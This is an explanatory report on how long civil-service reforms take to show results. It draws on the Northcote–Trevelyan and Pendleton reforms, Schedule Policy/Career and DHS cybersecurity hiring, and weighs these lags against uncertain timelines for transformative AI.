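# How long civil-service reform takes to pay off, and whether it can matter if transformative AI comes soon

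## Civil-service reform, payoff lags and AI timelines

Civil-service reform is a change to how a government hires, pays, protects or manages its permanent staff, or to the procedures they must follow, meant to make the government work better. Such reforms tend to be slow. A new hiring rule does not affect officials already in post, and years can pass between the decision to reform and any improvement an outsider could measure. Many forecasters think artificial intelligence could transform economies and governments within a few years, though others expect it to take much longer. A government that begins a reform today therefore cannot know whether the benefits will arrive before, during or long after that transformation.

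### What a civil service does

The civil service stays in place when elections change the politicians in charge. GSDRC's *What is the civil service?*, a guide from a research service on governance and development, defines it as the core administrative arm of government, made up of the officials in ministries, departments and agencies who advise on policy, carry it out and run the daily business. Some definitions also include the police, teachers, health workers and the armed forces, but the narrower one is usual.

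Much of a civil service's work is moving files correctly from one desk to the next. *Government Analytics Using Data on the Quality of Administrative Processes*, a World Bank handbook chapter by Adjabeng, Adomako-Gyasi and colleagues, cites a finding by Rasul, Rogger and Williams that 73% of activities in Ghana's civil service are "processing tasks". Even one welfare payment needs budget officers to make sure the money is there, contracting officers to arrange the means of transfer, and accounting officers to keep a paper trail that makes theft harder.

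Reform produced entry by examination and permanence in office, which people in many countries now take for granted. In *Bureaucracy and Development*, Besley, Burgess and colleagues (2022) identify Britain's Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854 as a milestone. It introduced competitive entry exams, promotion by transparent rules and a service that stayed in place when ministers changed. The Pendleton Act of 1883 made similar changes in the United States, targeting patronage, the practice of giving government jobs in return for political support.

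### The main kinds of reform

Besley and colleagues also offer a compact way to see what a reform can act on. They write an official's performance, y, as

y = g(θ, e, ν)

where θ is the official's type (roughly, ability and motivation), e is effort, and ν stands for the features of the task and of the unit in which the official works.

Merit hiring, which selects people by exam or qualification instead of by connection, acts on θ. It usually comes with job protection, meaning rules against dismissal for political reasons, and the two together are called a merit system. The German sociologist Max Weber saw secure tenure as what officials receive in exchange for loyalty to the duties of the office. But protection can also make poor performers hard to remove, so reformers do not all agree on it. In *The How We Need Now*, an agenda for the US federal government from the Niskanen Center, a policy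 organisation in Washington, Pahlka and Greenway (2024) want agencies to be able to hire the right people and also to fire the wrong ones.

Pay reform can act on θ too, since better pay may attract better applicants. But GSDRC notes that the pay and employment reforms of the 1980s and 1990s tended to put short-term savings first. Performance management acts on e. Managers set targets, measure results, and tie promotions, bonuses or desirable postings to those results. This approach spread through rich countries from the late 1970s under the name New Public Management. Training makes existing officials more capable.

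Simplifying procedure changes ν by removing forms, approvals and reviews that officials must get through before they can deliver a result. Pahlka and Greenway describe a cycle in which critics worried about accountability demand more procedure, officials use it to protect themselves, and the accumulated burden leaves them less able to deliver anything for which they could be held accountable. Beyond these six kinds of reform, GSDRC also lists decentralisation and citizen-led reform, although these mostly move power from one body to another.

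The distinction between θ, e and ν matters for timing. A reform that works by changing who the officials are takes effect only as staff leave and are replaced. One that changes the effort or tasks of existing staff could in principle show results soon after the new rules take hold.

### The payoff lag

The payoff lag is the time from the decision to reform until performance measurably changes. It should be measured to both the first effect and the full effect, because these can be many years apart.

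In a hypothetical case, a legislature decides in January 2027 that a benefits agency must hire by exam. Writing the regulations and setting up the exams takes two years, so the law comes into force in January 2029. Those two years are the enactment lag, the part of the payoff lag that passes before the new rules apply to anyone. The first recruits start work that year. The first effect comes in January 2031, four years after the decision, when there are enough recruits for the agency's error rate to fall by more than its usual year-to-year variation. But turnover replaces only half of the old staff by the late 2030s. If the gain grows in proportion to the share of new staff, the reform has delivered about half of its eventual gain by then, and the full effect comes in the 2040s or later.

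Two writers could both be right if one reports that this reform took four years to work and the other reports well over a decade, because they may have different dates in mind. Such differences may explain much of the apparent disagreement about how slow reform is.

The definition also includes the word "measurably", so any estimate of a payoff lag depends partly on how good the measurement was. A precise measure might detect a change in 2031 that a noisy one might miss until 2036, even if the officials' behavior was the same.

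### How researchers measure performance

Most government output has no market price, and many public goals are too vague or varied to measure. Researchers usually deal with this by studying tasks they can count. In *Government Analytics Using Administrative Case Data*, another chapter of the World Bank handbook, Best, Fenizia and Khan explain how to do this for benefits, purchasing and tax.

The obvious measure for a benefits office is the number of claims it processes per full-time worker. The trouble is that claims differ in difficulty. Italy's social security agency deals with this by sorting claims into more than 1,000 categories and giving each a weight, in minutes, from timings that its staff take in an excellent, an average and a mediocre office. An office's output is then the sum, over all categories, of the number of claims times the weight:

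output = Σ (claims in category v × minutes for category v)

Suppose two offices are the same size. The first clears 200 claims weighted at 20 minutes each, and the second clears 150 weighted at 40 minutes each. The first office is ahead on a plain count of claims, but the second did more work by the weighted measure, with 6,000 minutes compared with 4,000.

Measuring volume alone would still reward an official who rubber-stamped every application, so Best and colleagues also want a measure of errors. An agency can pay someone who is not entitled or refuse someone who is. Appeals reveal only wrongful refusals, since nobody appeals against money received in error, so the agency has to audit a random sample of its decisions. Processing time is another common measure and matters a good deal to the person waiting, but it overlaps with volume because offices that work fast also clear more applications.

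In purchasing, the natural measure is cost per unit, the price an agency pays for the same item. To make sure they were comparing the same items, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, whose work the chapter describes, used the wording of contracts to sort about 15 million Russian purchases into narrow product categories. They then checked for delays, cost overruns, complaints and other signs that a low price came with a bad contract. Adjabeng and colleagues point out that an officer may also obtain low prices by breaking the rules of the public service, which these checks can miss.

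Researchers can also use counts to compare countries. For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Chong, LaPorta and colleagues posted ten letters to non-existent business addresses in each of 159 countries and timed their return to the United States. About 60% came back, after more than six months on average. This measures postal service cleanly, but it covers only one small part of government.

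Most comparisons of whole governments rely instead on ratings. The best known are the World Bank's, which combine 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms and the judgements of experts. Ratings are useful because corruption leaves few records, officials may not apply the laws on the books, and governments find it harder to manipulate outside opinion than their own records, as Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*. They also warn that ideology, expectations or recent events can sway perceptions, and that the World Bank's ratings are "not designed to evaluate the impacts of specific reforms".

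Two further problems make it hard to date a payoff from these scores. First, the scores are imprecise. The government effectiveness score rose in 65% of economies between 2004 and 2024, but across the six dimensions the World Bank rates, only about 7% of economies improved by more than the margins of error. Second, some of the sources appear only every few years, and the World Bank carries the old value forward in between. This hardly alters a country's level, but it can smooth out or delay the changes a researcher wants to date. A drop in an agency's error rate is much better evidence that something changed and when.

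Output counts are seriously limited because they exist mainly for junior and specialised jobs. GSDRC's *What do we know about civil service reform?* makes the related point that tangible results are hard to identify outside direct service delivery. Most of the work of an official who advises a minister on how to respond to a new technology cannot be counted the way a claims clerk's can, so it is harder to establish how reform affects it.

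### Transformative AI and AI timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, counts AI as transformative if, for example, it has doubled the global rate of technological progress, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or could take over from humanity if its goals were bad. Ord admits that the boundary is vague. He chooses this threshold rather than a test of the systems' intelligence because it is the one that matters for planning. Many plans need to produce their benefits before that point, and those that take longer are likely to be severely disrupted.

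An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Ord thinks it is a mistake to state one as a single year, as people often do. A timeline is better stated as a spread of probabilities over years. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, and it would take unusual confidence to assume that one's own side is right. Individual experts are also unsure. Their forecasts typically peak in the near future but have a long tail of later years, so even the most likely year may be a poor guide. For example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's curve for AI that matches top human experts peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then.

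This difference matters in practice to anyone weighing a slow reform. The invented hiring law above has its first effect in 2031, so it would be too late to help if transformative AI were certain to arrive in 2030, but would deliver nearly all of its benefit in time if the date were 2060. With a spread of dates, a planner can estimate how much of the probability lies after 2031 and how much lies after the 2040s. Usually, some of it will lie after each.

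### Ordinary officials in an AI transition

Much of the work of managing a transition to transformative AI would probably fall to officials whose jobs are not specifically about AI, so general administrative competence could affect how the transition goes. It might not matter much, though, if specialists, companies and a handful of political leaders make all the decisions that count.

Procurement is one example. Governments that want to use AI, or to check what private firms are doing with it, will have to buy systems and computing services, and ordinary contracting staff run the purchasing. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) lists convoluted procurement and scarce technical talent among the reasons US agencies lag behind private firms in adopting AI. Vaintrob argues that an agency without experienced staff may be unable to judge rival products or oversee its suppliers, and so becomes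 more exposed to their influence.

Another is benefits administration. Large job losses from AI would send people to unemployment offices, which in the United States the states run. No such wave has appeared, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), but in October 2026 Senate Democrats introduced a bill that would prepare for one by letting benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. States would still have to carry out such a law, and New York's decades-old system does not work on smartphones and sometimes requires businesses to fax information, according to *NY unemployment recipients brace for delays during system upgrade* (Campbell and Chen, 2026). To replace it, the state planned to close the whole system for nine to twelve days from 2 November 2026, when about 106,000 people were claiming benefits each week.

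Emergency response would matter if AI contributed to a sudden disaster, such as an attack on a power grid. Predicting such a disaster is not enough. Pahlka and Greenway recall that forecasters predicted the track and strength of Hurricane Helene almost exactly in 2024, but officials still failed to persuade many residents to leave, and others went without power and water for weeks.

Better administration may not be enough. Vaintrob doubts that normal levels of government competence could cope with the speed and complexity of AI-driven problems, and adds that polarisation and leaders' poor judgement could undo a capable administration. GSDRC reports the view that, in general, a good civil service is necessary for good government but doesn't guarantee it, while a bad one is sufficient to produce bad government. Vaintrob still insists that governments must build whatever capacity they need in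 advance, because hiring, training and new systems all take time.

The value of starting a reform now depends on two questions. The first is how long each kind of reform takes to reach its first effect and its full effect. The second is how much a late payoff is worth when nobody knows whether transformative AI will arrive before or after it.

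## Passing a reform and putting its rules into force

Before new rules come into force, a government has to find out what is wrong, win enough political support, pass a law or issue an order, and write detailed rules. It may also have to defend those rules in court or bargain over them with unions. Personnel offices then need new job descriptions, exams and pay scales. The table gives the enactment lag for four reforms, with one measured from two starting points.

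| Reform | Clock starts | Rules in force | Enactment lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition for British civil-service jobs | Report published, February 1854 | June 1870 | 16 years |
| The same reform | Gladstone becomes prime minister, December 1868 | June 1870 | 18 months |
| US Homeland Security's cybersecurity hiring system | Law signed, December 2014 | November 2021 | 6 years 11 months |
| US job category first called Schedule F | Second order signed, January 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
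| US Civil Service Reform Act | President's proposal, March 1978 | January 1979 | 10 months |

### Britain's wait for political agreement

Britain diagnosed the problems in its civil service quickly. In April 1853 William Gladstone, then chancellor of the exchequer, had the Treasury commission an inquiry from Charles Trevelyan, its senior official, and Stafford Northcote, Gladstone's former private secretary. They signed the Northcote–Trevelyan report that November, and Parliament received it in February 1854. The report recommended entry exams, but the government still had to introduce them.

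Political agreement took much longer. Ministers and senior officials controlled appointments, and many did not want to give up that power. The government fell early in 1855, during the Crimean War. Its successor set up a Civil Service Commission that May to test candidates, but departments still chose who could sit the tests. In 1859 Parliament made the commission's certificate a condition of a pension for most new entrants, which gave departments a reason to take the tests seriously. General open competition came only with an order of 4 June 1870, when Gladstone was prime minister. It applied only where the head of a department agreed, and the Foreign Office and the Home Office stayed out.

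Most of the sixteen years were spent waiting for ministers who wanted the reform. No cabinet had decided on open competition in 1854, and Gladstone's government issued the order about eighteen months after taking office. For a forecast that assumes such ministers are already in power, eighteen months is a better guide than sixteen years.

### Seven years to build a hiring system

The Department of Homeland Security took almost seven years to put a hiring and pay reform into force after Congress authorized it. In December 2014, Congress used a law mainly about Border Patrol pay to let the department create its own system for hiring and paying cybersecurity staff, outside the ordinary federal rules. The department then had to design new ways to assess applicants and set their pay, and write the regulations for both. It published the regulations in August 2021 and opened the Cybersecurity Talent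 Management System that November.

The system recruited slowly after it opened. The first hire took six months, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*. Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022) reported from internal documents that the department had hoped to make 150 offers by the end of September 2022 but had hired only about four people by late August. The total was still about 80 in April 2023, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). By 2024, ExecutiveGov reported, the department had made 345 offers and employed 189 people hired through the system.

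The department's chief information officer, Hysen (2024), told Congress that nearly 25,000 applications had arrived since the launch, so a shortage of applicants does not explain these numbers. Fewer than one in a hundred applications had led to a hire. Many of the applicants may have been unsuitable, but the department also had trouble hiring suitable ones.

Security vetting is one reason federal cybersecurity jobs are slow to fill. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, planned to make more use of the special system after heavy staff losses in 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In September 2026 it had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. Some of them may have come through ordinary hiring, but people chosen through the special system still need to be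 vetted.

Of these cases, this one is the most useful for estimating how long it takes to build a new hiring system, because the start date is clear and the legal authority was never in doubt. But one department's experience is not enough to establish a typical lag, and a more capable team might have finished sooner.

### Schedule F, revoked and revived

Donald Trump took a faster route on 21 October 2020, when he signed an executive order, a directive that a president can issue without a vote in Congress. It created a job category called Schedule F for career officials in policy-related posts, who would lose most of their protection against dismissal. Joe Biden revoked the order 93 days later, on 22 January 2021, before any agency had moved anyone into the category.

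Trump revived the idea on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. People disagree about whether it is meant to improve performance, but its dates are informative either way. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* gives its purpose as ensuring that officials who influence policy can be removed for misconduct or poor performance. The Leadership Now Project, which tracks the legal challenges, describes it in *AFGE & AFSCME v. OPM* as enabling political loyalty tests.

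The second attempt took longer partly because Biden's administration had prepared for it. In April 2024 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central personnel agency, had issued a regulation that let officials keep their protections if their jobs moved into such a category. Under Trump, OPM had to replace that regulation. It proposed a new one in April 2025, took public comments, and published the final version in February 2026. The new regulation took effect in March, and on 3 June Trump signed the order that moved people into the category.

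About three months passed before the proposal, eleven more during rule-making, and another three before the final order. The paperwork was much quicker. In a memo, OPM (2026) gave agencies seven days to process a form for each employee, with every transfer dated 3 June.

The reform also covered fewer employees than planned. In his January 2025 order, Trump promised to remove the protections of about 50,000 employees, but the June 2026 order covered just over 8,000, according to *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) described this as more restrained than expected but still likely to transform the upper ranks of the service. Defense One (2026) reported that affected staff's whistleblower complaints would now go to their own agency's lawyers instead of the independent Office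 of Special Counsel.

As of mid-July 2026 the category was in force, but its exact reach was unclear. Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, reported that the administration had published few documents about which jobs it had moved, and that more than 50 Democratic members of Congress were demanding details.

Schedule Policy/Career was also easier to put into force than the cybersecurity system. It took protections away from people already in their jobs, so the government did not need a new exam, a new pay scale or any recruits. Its sixteen months are therefore a poor basis for predicting how long a new hiring system would take.

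### Lawsuits and bargaining

Court cases can add delays that a government does not control. In March 2025 Trump signed an order ending collective bargaining for staff at many agencies, including most staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department then tried to cancel its union contracts. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge rejects VA's third attempt to cancel union contracts* that a federal judge blocked the third attempt in August 2026, just before the planned cancellation.

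By 20 November the judge's injunction was on hold during an appeal. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reported that the judge accused the department of "subverting" the injunction but said she could not change its terms because the appeal was largely about its scope. Nearly twenty months after the order, the future of the contracts was still unsettled.

A lawsuit does not always delay a reform. Unions and other groups had filed several cases against the Schedule Policy/Career regulation before March 2026, according to the Leadership Now Project, but it still took effect. Unless a judge blocks the rules, officials can carry them out, at the risk of having to undo the work later.

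Opponents can also sue once a reform is well under way. On 6 November 2025, three unions sued over Trump's Merit Hiring Plan, more than five months after the administration issued it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*, they objected to an essay question asking applicants how they would advance the president's orders and priorities, arguing that it makes federal employment depend on political loyalty.

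### Job descriptions, exams and time to hire

The same plan shows how much work remains after a president signs an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) sets out the usual steps. An agency first analyses the job, listing its tasks and the skills they require. It then advertises the post, assesses the applicants and selects one. The agency can reuse an old analysis if the job has hardly changed, but this is less useful when a reform changes what officials do or how agencies test applicants' ability to do it.

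Trump ordered the hiring reform on 20 January 2025, and his officials issued the plan about four months later, on 29 May. The plan required standard job descriptions for the most common federal occupations, tied to 135 categories of work for which OPM already had assessments. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) set January to March 2026 as the period for agencies to start introducing structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions.

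OPM also wants agencies to test applicants' skills for every position in fiscal 2027, which ends that September, up from about 20% of positions in fiscal 2024. If agencies reach the target only at the end of that fiscal year, the new assessments will have taken two years and eight months to spread across the government. Agencies could easily miss the target, and OPM lists resistance to dropping applicants' self-assessments as a risk.

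A reform meant to speed up hiring can also add steps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the plan requires four essay questions for all but the most junior grades, and that an October 2025 order requires a committee in each agency to approve every vacancy the agency creates or fills. These steps may help political leaders control hiring, but they also take time.

Once the rules are in force, hiring a recruit still takes months. OPM gives the average federal time to hire as 101 days in fiscal 2024, with a target of 80 days for both fiscal 2026 and 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the 101 days into 55 from a manager's request to an accepted offer and 46 more until the recruit started work. (It compares the total with a benchmark of 90 days instead of 80.) Faster selection alone would therefore not shorten the last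 46 days, nearly half of the wait.

The government has long struggled to meet this target. Federal News Network's *Hiring times down, but still not fast enough* (July 2011) reported that the average hiring time had dropped in one year from roughly 180 days to just over 100, and that the goal was already 80. Thirteen years later the average was about the same. Perhaps the first push removed the easy delays and left the harder ones. Even the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits other agencies for Congress, needed about 103 days in fiscal 2024 to fill the jobs it considers most important, according to its Office of Inspector General.

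But reaching the target would save only 21 days per hire. Although that could matter a lot to a good candidate with another offer, it is a small part of a payoff lag of several years, most of which comes before an agency advertises the job or after the recruit arrives.

### Orders and statutes

Executive orders are quick because they need only the president's signature, but the next president can revoke them just as easily. Schedule F lasted 93 days the first time. A regulation is harder to undo because the next administration has to go through rule-making again to replace it, as the Trump administration had to do with Biden's regulation. A law passed by the legislature is harder still to remove. The 2014 law on cybersecurity hiring stayed in force through two changes of president before the department hired anyone under it.

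The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 has lasted much longer, and opponents of a new policy could still use it in court nearly 48 years after it passed. In August 2026 unions sued OPM over two new regulations on performance and firing. One of them lets OPM declare current employees unsuitable and order their removal, according to AFGE (2026), the union leading the case. The unions accuse OPM of violating the 1978 act, according to a news summary published alongside *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026).

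Britain is a partial exception. Its commission and open competitions rested on executive orders, and Parliament did not put appointment on merit into statute until 2010. The orders lasted because later governments generally wanted to keep them. An order can last if both main parties support it, but a disputed one may not survive the next election.

This matters most for slow reforms. In the United States, a reform that needs ten years to produce results must survive at least two presidential elections, and reversals do harm of their own. Taking an extra year to pass a statute could be worthwhile for such a reform. An order may be the better choice for a reform that should produce results within two years.

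### What a determined government can speed up

The 1978 act shows that a reform can pass and take effect quickly. After a review in 1977, Jimmy Carter sent his proposals to Congress on 2 March 1978 and signed the act on 13 October. Its main provisions took effect on 11 January 1979, ten months after the proposal. Carter made the bill a priority, and his party controlled both houses of Congress.

The parts of the act that required new systems came later. The Senior Executive Service, a new corps of top managers, began in July 1979. Agencies had until October 1981, three years after Carter signed the act, to introduce merit pay for middle managers. Even with strong political support, building a pay system took far longer than passing the law.

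A determined government can therefore speed up drafting and paperwork, and political agreement too if it has the votes. It can also do some work in parallel, such as designing exams while the legislature debates the bill. Rule-making is harder to shorten because US law generally requires OPM to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments, and a rushed regulation may be easier to defeat in court. More money and staff would help with exams, pay systems and security vetting, but officials would still have to design the systems, test them and check each recruit.

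The three fast cases in the table took ten to eighteen months. At that pace, a reform that a government decided on in December 2026 would come into force between October 2027 and June 2028. This range is optimistic because all three reforms had a leader who wanted them and none depended on building a complete hiring system first. It also leaves out reforms that never passed.

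## Replacing staff: US post offices and customs houses after 1883

Once its rules are in force, a hiring reform changes an agency's staff only as fast as existing employees leave or the agency adds jobs. This second delay may well be longer than the enactment lag.

### How fast an agency changes its staff

The length of this wait depends on the replacement rate, r, the share of its staff that an agency loses and replaces each year. If every official is equally likely to leave, a share 1 − r of the original staff remains after one year, (1 − r)² after two years, and (1 − r)^t after t years. This gives

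share replaced after t years = 1 − (1 − r)^t

If 13% of staff leave each year, an agency of 1,000 people keeps 870 of its original staff after one year, 757 after two and 498 after five. It makes 650 appointments in those five years but replaces only 502 of the original staff, because some recruits leave too.

| Replacement rate | Replaced after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Time to replace half |
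|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 27% | 46% | 71% | 11 years |
| 13% | 50% | 75% | 94% | 5 years |
| 16% | 58% | 83% | 97% | 4 years |

Suppose that recruits who pass a new exam make 20% fewer errors than the people they replace. If an agency replaces 6% of its staff each year, its errors would fall by only about 5% after five years, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide. At 13% a year, they would fall by 10%. Both figures are on the high side because they assume that recruits need no time to learn the job.

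*Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) cites an official turnover figure of 16% for the US federal government in 2019. That figure includes temporary and seasonal workers, so permanent staff must turn over more slowly. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) found that between January and August 2026 federal employees left at about their usual rate, while hiring ran about a quarter below normal. If the 2019 figure is still typical, and hiring normally matches departures, the government is now replacing about 12% of its staff a year, or 47% over five years. For permanent staff alone, the 6% row of the table may be more accurate.

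The average also includes jobs with almost no hiring. According to Haddad, the Department of Veterans Affairs had hired six disability claims examiners in 2026, compared with about 1,000 in a usual year, although some 2,600 had left since January 2025. A new exam for claims examiners, however good, would have affected only those six hires.

Departures help a hiring reform only if the agency fills the vacancies. In 2025 the Trump administration offered federal staff several months' pay if they agreed to resign. By August 2026 agencies had replaced about 20,600 of the people who accepted, according to *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). OPM disputed the analysis behind this number and pointed out that, by the same analysis, about 85% of those who left had not been replaced.

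The formula can also be too optimistic because some officials are more likely to leave than others. Haddad found that three in ten of the new officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement had already left. Where recruits leave faster than veterans, much of the turnover is recruits replacing other recruits, and the original staff stay longer than they would if everyone left at the average rate.

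### The Pendleton Act in the post office

The Pendleton Act is an unusually good test of civil-service reform's effects, because the government applied it to some offices a decade before others and kept records of how well they worked. Under patronage, the party in power had expected federal employees to campaign for it and hand over part of their salaries. In 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield, which turned reform into a popular cause. Chester Arthur signed the act, which banned the compulsory contributions, in January 1883. Six months later, exams became compulsory for the jobs it covered.

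At first the act covered only post offices with at least 50 employees, in 23 cities. Over the next decade, about 30 more offices grew past that threshold and came under the act. In 1893, in his last weeks as president, Benjamin Harrison extended it to every post office with free home delivery, which added 556 cities.

Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used these two waves to test whether the reform improved the mail. They counted the errors that post offices made in directing mail to other cities. Clerks of the Railway Mail Service, a separate branch that routed mail over long distances, recorded each error and the office responsible, so postmasters had little control over the count. The data cover 2,319 cities between 1879 and 1901 but leave out mail misdirected within a city.

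Aneja and Xu compared the change in errors in reformed cities with the change in unreformed ones over the same years, because a change within one office could have had other causes, such as growth in the volume of mail. Suppose errors fell by 10% in the reformed cities and rose by 10% in the others. If errors would also have risen by 10% in the reformed cities without the reform, the reform cut them by about 18%.

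That condition matters a lot because the reformed offices were in bigger cities. In a draft of the paper, Aneja and Xu (2023) report that the two groups followed similar trends before the reform, although for the first wave they had only four years of earlier data, starting in 1879. When they allowed offices of different sizes to follow different trends, the estimated fall in errors shrank from 20% to about 15%. Neither new telegraph and railway links nor extra postal inspectors seem to explain the fall, and the result does not depend on any single city or state. The main estimate in Aneja and Xu's *Online Appendix for "Strengthening State Capacity"*, which accompanies the published version, works out at about 18%.

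Productivity also rose, at least in the cities reformed in 1883, for which there are suitable records. Each carrier handled 8–10% more mail, and the cost of handling a given amount of mail fell by 10–12%. The offices had not taken on significantly more staff, and their workload had not fallen.

Aneja and Xu follow each office from four years before the reform to eight years after. The gap between reformed and unreformed offices opened after the reform, widened gradually and then levelled off, so the full effect arrived within eight years and the first effect sooner. Exams started six months after Arthur signed the act, so waiting for the law to take effect adds very little time for the first group of offices.

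### Why the mail improved before the staff changed

Eight years is quick for a hiring reform, and better hiring does not seem to have produced the gain. Five years after the rules took effect, patronage appointees still made up half the staff of the average reformed office. For new recruits alone to cut an office's errors by 20% at that point, they would have had to make 40% fewer errors than the people they replaced. Aneja and Xu found no sign of such a difference. Recruits hired after the reform were much like earlier ones in age, literacy, race and place of birth. These are crude measures of ability, and replacing one clerk who held up everyone else could have helped more than that clerk's share of the staff suggests. But if better hiring had been the main cause, the gain should have kept growing as exam recruits replaced patronage appointees, and it levelled off instead.

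The reform had a much clearer effect on how long people stayed. In the 2023 draft, 18% of postal workers left in an average year, with peaks around presidential elections, and the reform lowered that rate by about five percentage points. The drop was as large for people hired under patronage as for those who had passed an exam. Errors also fell most in election years, when unreformed offices lost the most staff. The researchers first thought better selection might explain the improvement, but Xu says in the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024) that the main cause seems to be "a reduction in turnover".

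This account also fits the gain's gradual rise and levelling off. An office stops losing clerks for political reasons as soon as the rule applies, but the clerks it keeps need time to build experience. After some years, experience settles at a higher level and the gain stops growing.

With the exit rate down from 18% to 13%, the replacement formula gives a staff half replaced after five years, which is what Aneja and Xu observed. The match may be partly luck, since the appendix to the published version puts the fall in exits at 13 points rather than 5. Either way, the reform slowed the hiring of exam recruits by reducing exits. At the old exit rate of 18%, they would have filled 63% of posts after five years. A merit system that combines exams with job security keeps its experienced staff, including patronage appointees, and so has fewer openings for exam recruits.

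"Protection from dismissal" is a loose description here, because the Pendleton Act gave nobody tenure. Johnson and Libecap (1994) explain in *The Continuing Political Conflict over Control of Federal Employees* that the act prohibited removing officials for refusing to pay political contributions or do party work, but otherwise left the power to dismiss unchanged. Presidents and Congress gradually added stronger protection over later decades.

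Moreira and Pérez suggest that turnover fell anyway because a party boss who could no longer give a clerk's job to a friend had much less reason to fire the clerk. So a rule that formally applied only to applicants immediately made jobs more secure for people hired years earlier. This makes it harder to separate selecting new staff from changing conditions for existing staff, since the same exam did both. Its effect on existing staff came first and accounts for most of the measured gain.

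### Better recruits in the customs houses

The same act had less encouraging results at the customs houses. The Customs Service collected more than half of federal revenue in the early 1880s, and reformers considered it one of the worst cases of patronage. An official inquiry in New York in 1877 found clerks who "performed no duties at all". In the published version of their study, Moreira and Pérez (2024) conclude that exams brought in better-qualified staff and reduced turnover but did not make the service significantly more cost-effective.

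The act covered the 11 customs districts with at least 50 employees, and Moreira and Pérez's working paper compares these with smaller districts. They used earlier population censuses to find employees' previous occupations. New hires in jobs that required an exam were nine percentage points more likely to have had a professional occupation, such as law or accountancy. This was a big increase, since fewer than one in ten new hires had such a background before the reform. But across the whole staff, old and new, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

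Turnover fell here as well. In comparable districts, 47% of employees left within two years, and the reform cut this by about a quarter. Nearly all the reduction came around the two changes of party in the White House, in 1885 and 1889, which further supports the idea that exams worked by removing a motive for firing people.

To measure cost-effectiveness, Moreira and Pérez divided the revenue each district collected by what it spent. They found no clear change in revenue, spending or the ratio between them, either over the first ten years or when they left out the first five to allow for a slow start. The ratio captures the cost of collection, which reformers of the time had complained was high, but it does not measure whether officials cleared goods faster or applied the tariff more accurately.

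However, the estimates are imprecise because only 11 districts were reformed. They rule out a spending cut of more than 17% and a revenue increase of more than 21%, but exams could still have produced a smaller, useful improvement. Aneja and Xu note that their post office result falls within the customs study's margins of error.

The study is also a weak test of whether the benefits simply took longer to appear. Moreira and Pérez extended the data to twenty years after the reform and still found no gain. But by 1896 the government had brought almost every customs employee under the exam rules, so the later years had no unreformed group for comparison.

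Their explanation is that the reform had too many loopholes. Customs jobs paying less than $900 a year did not require an exam, so many districts created more of these jobs to keep rewarding party workers. The reform raised the share of employees in exempt jobs, which had been under 15%, by 18 percentage points, and the share among new hires by 26 points. Congress set the customs budget and did not reduce it, so a district could spend whatever it saved on jobs that now required an exam on hiring more people for exempt jobs. These people tended to have weaker backgrounds. In Burlington, Vermont, managers lowered salaries or changed job titles, which cut the number of jobs subject to examination from 21 to three within about three years.

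The replacement formula gives an idea of how much these exemptions slowed the change in staff. At the post-reform turnover rate of about 34% every two years, the districts would have replaced nearly nine-tenths of their staff in a decade. But in 1893 only about 60% of their employees had come in through an exam. Recruits who left quickly may explain part of the gap, but the exemptions must explain a good deal of it. The formula gives the fastest pace at which a hiring reform could change the staff, and managers who dislike the reform can keep the actual pace well below that.

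The head of each district, the collector of customs, also remained a political appointee. Moreira and Pérez tested whether collectors made a difference by examining 33 cases in which one died in office. Spending changed more than usual around these deaths, which suggests that collectors mattered, though the evidence for cost-effectiveness is weaker. If collectors did matter, the reform applied to the clerks but not to the person with the most influence over results.

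Large post offices also kept politically appointed heads, but they had no salary exemption, so once an office came under the act, the exam rules applied to every clerk and letter carrier. This may be one reason the mail improved and customs collection apparently did not, though the two studies also measure very different things. Misdirected letters depend almost entirely on the people sorting them, while customs revenue also depends on trade and tariffs.

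### From a tenth of federal jobs to four-fifths

A reform that works within eight years in one office can still take decades to affect a whole government. Johnson and Libecap report that the merit system covered slightly more than 10% of federal civilian jobs in 1884 and 80% in 1921. Presidents made most of the extensions by executive order, usually adding one group of jobs at a time. The measured improvement at the post offices reformed in 1893 began ten years after the act passed, and reform reached other agencies even later.

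This gradual approach suited the Civil Service Commission, which ran the exams and wanted to test them in the large offices where patronage was thought to do the most harm, without causing serious trouble if the experiment failed. Starting small may also have helped the act survive. In 1886, with a Democrat in the White House for the first time in a generation, a Democratic senator tried to repeal it, and the Senate voted him down 33 to 6. None of the eight later repeal bills got out of committee.

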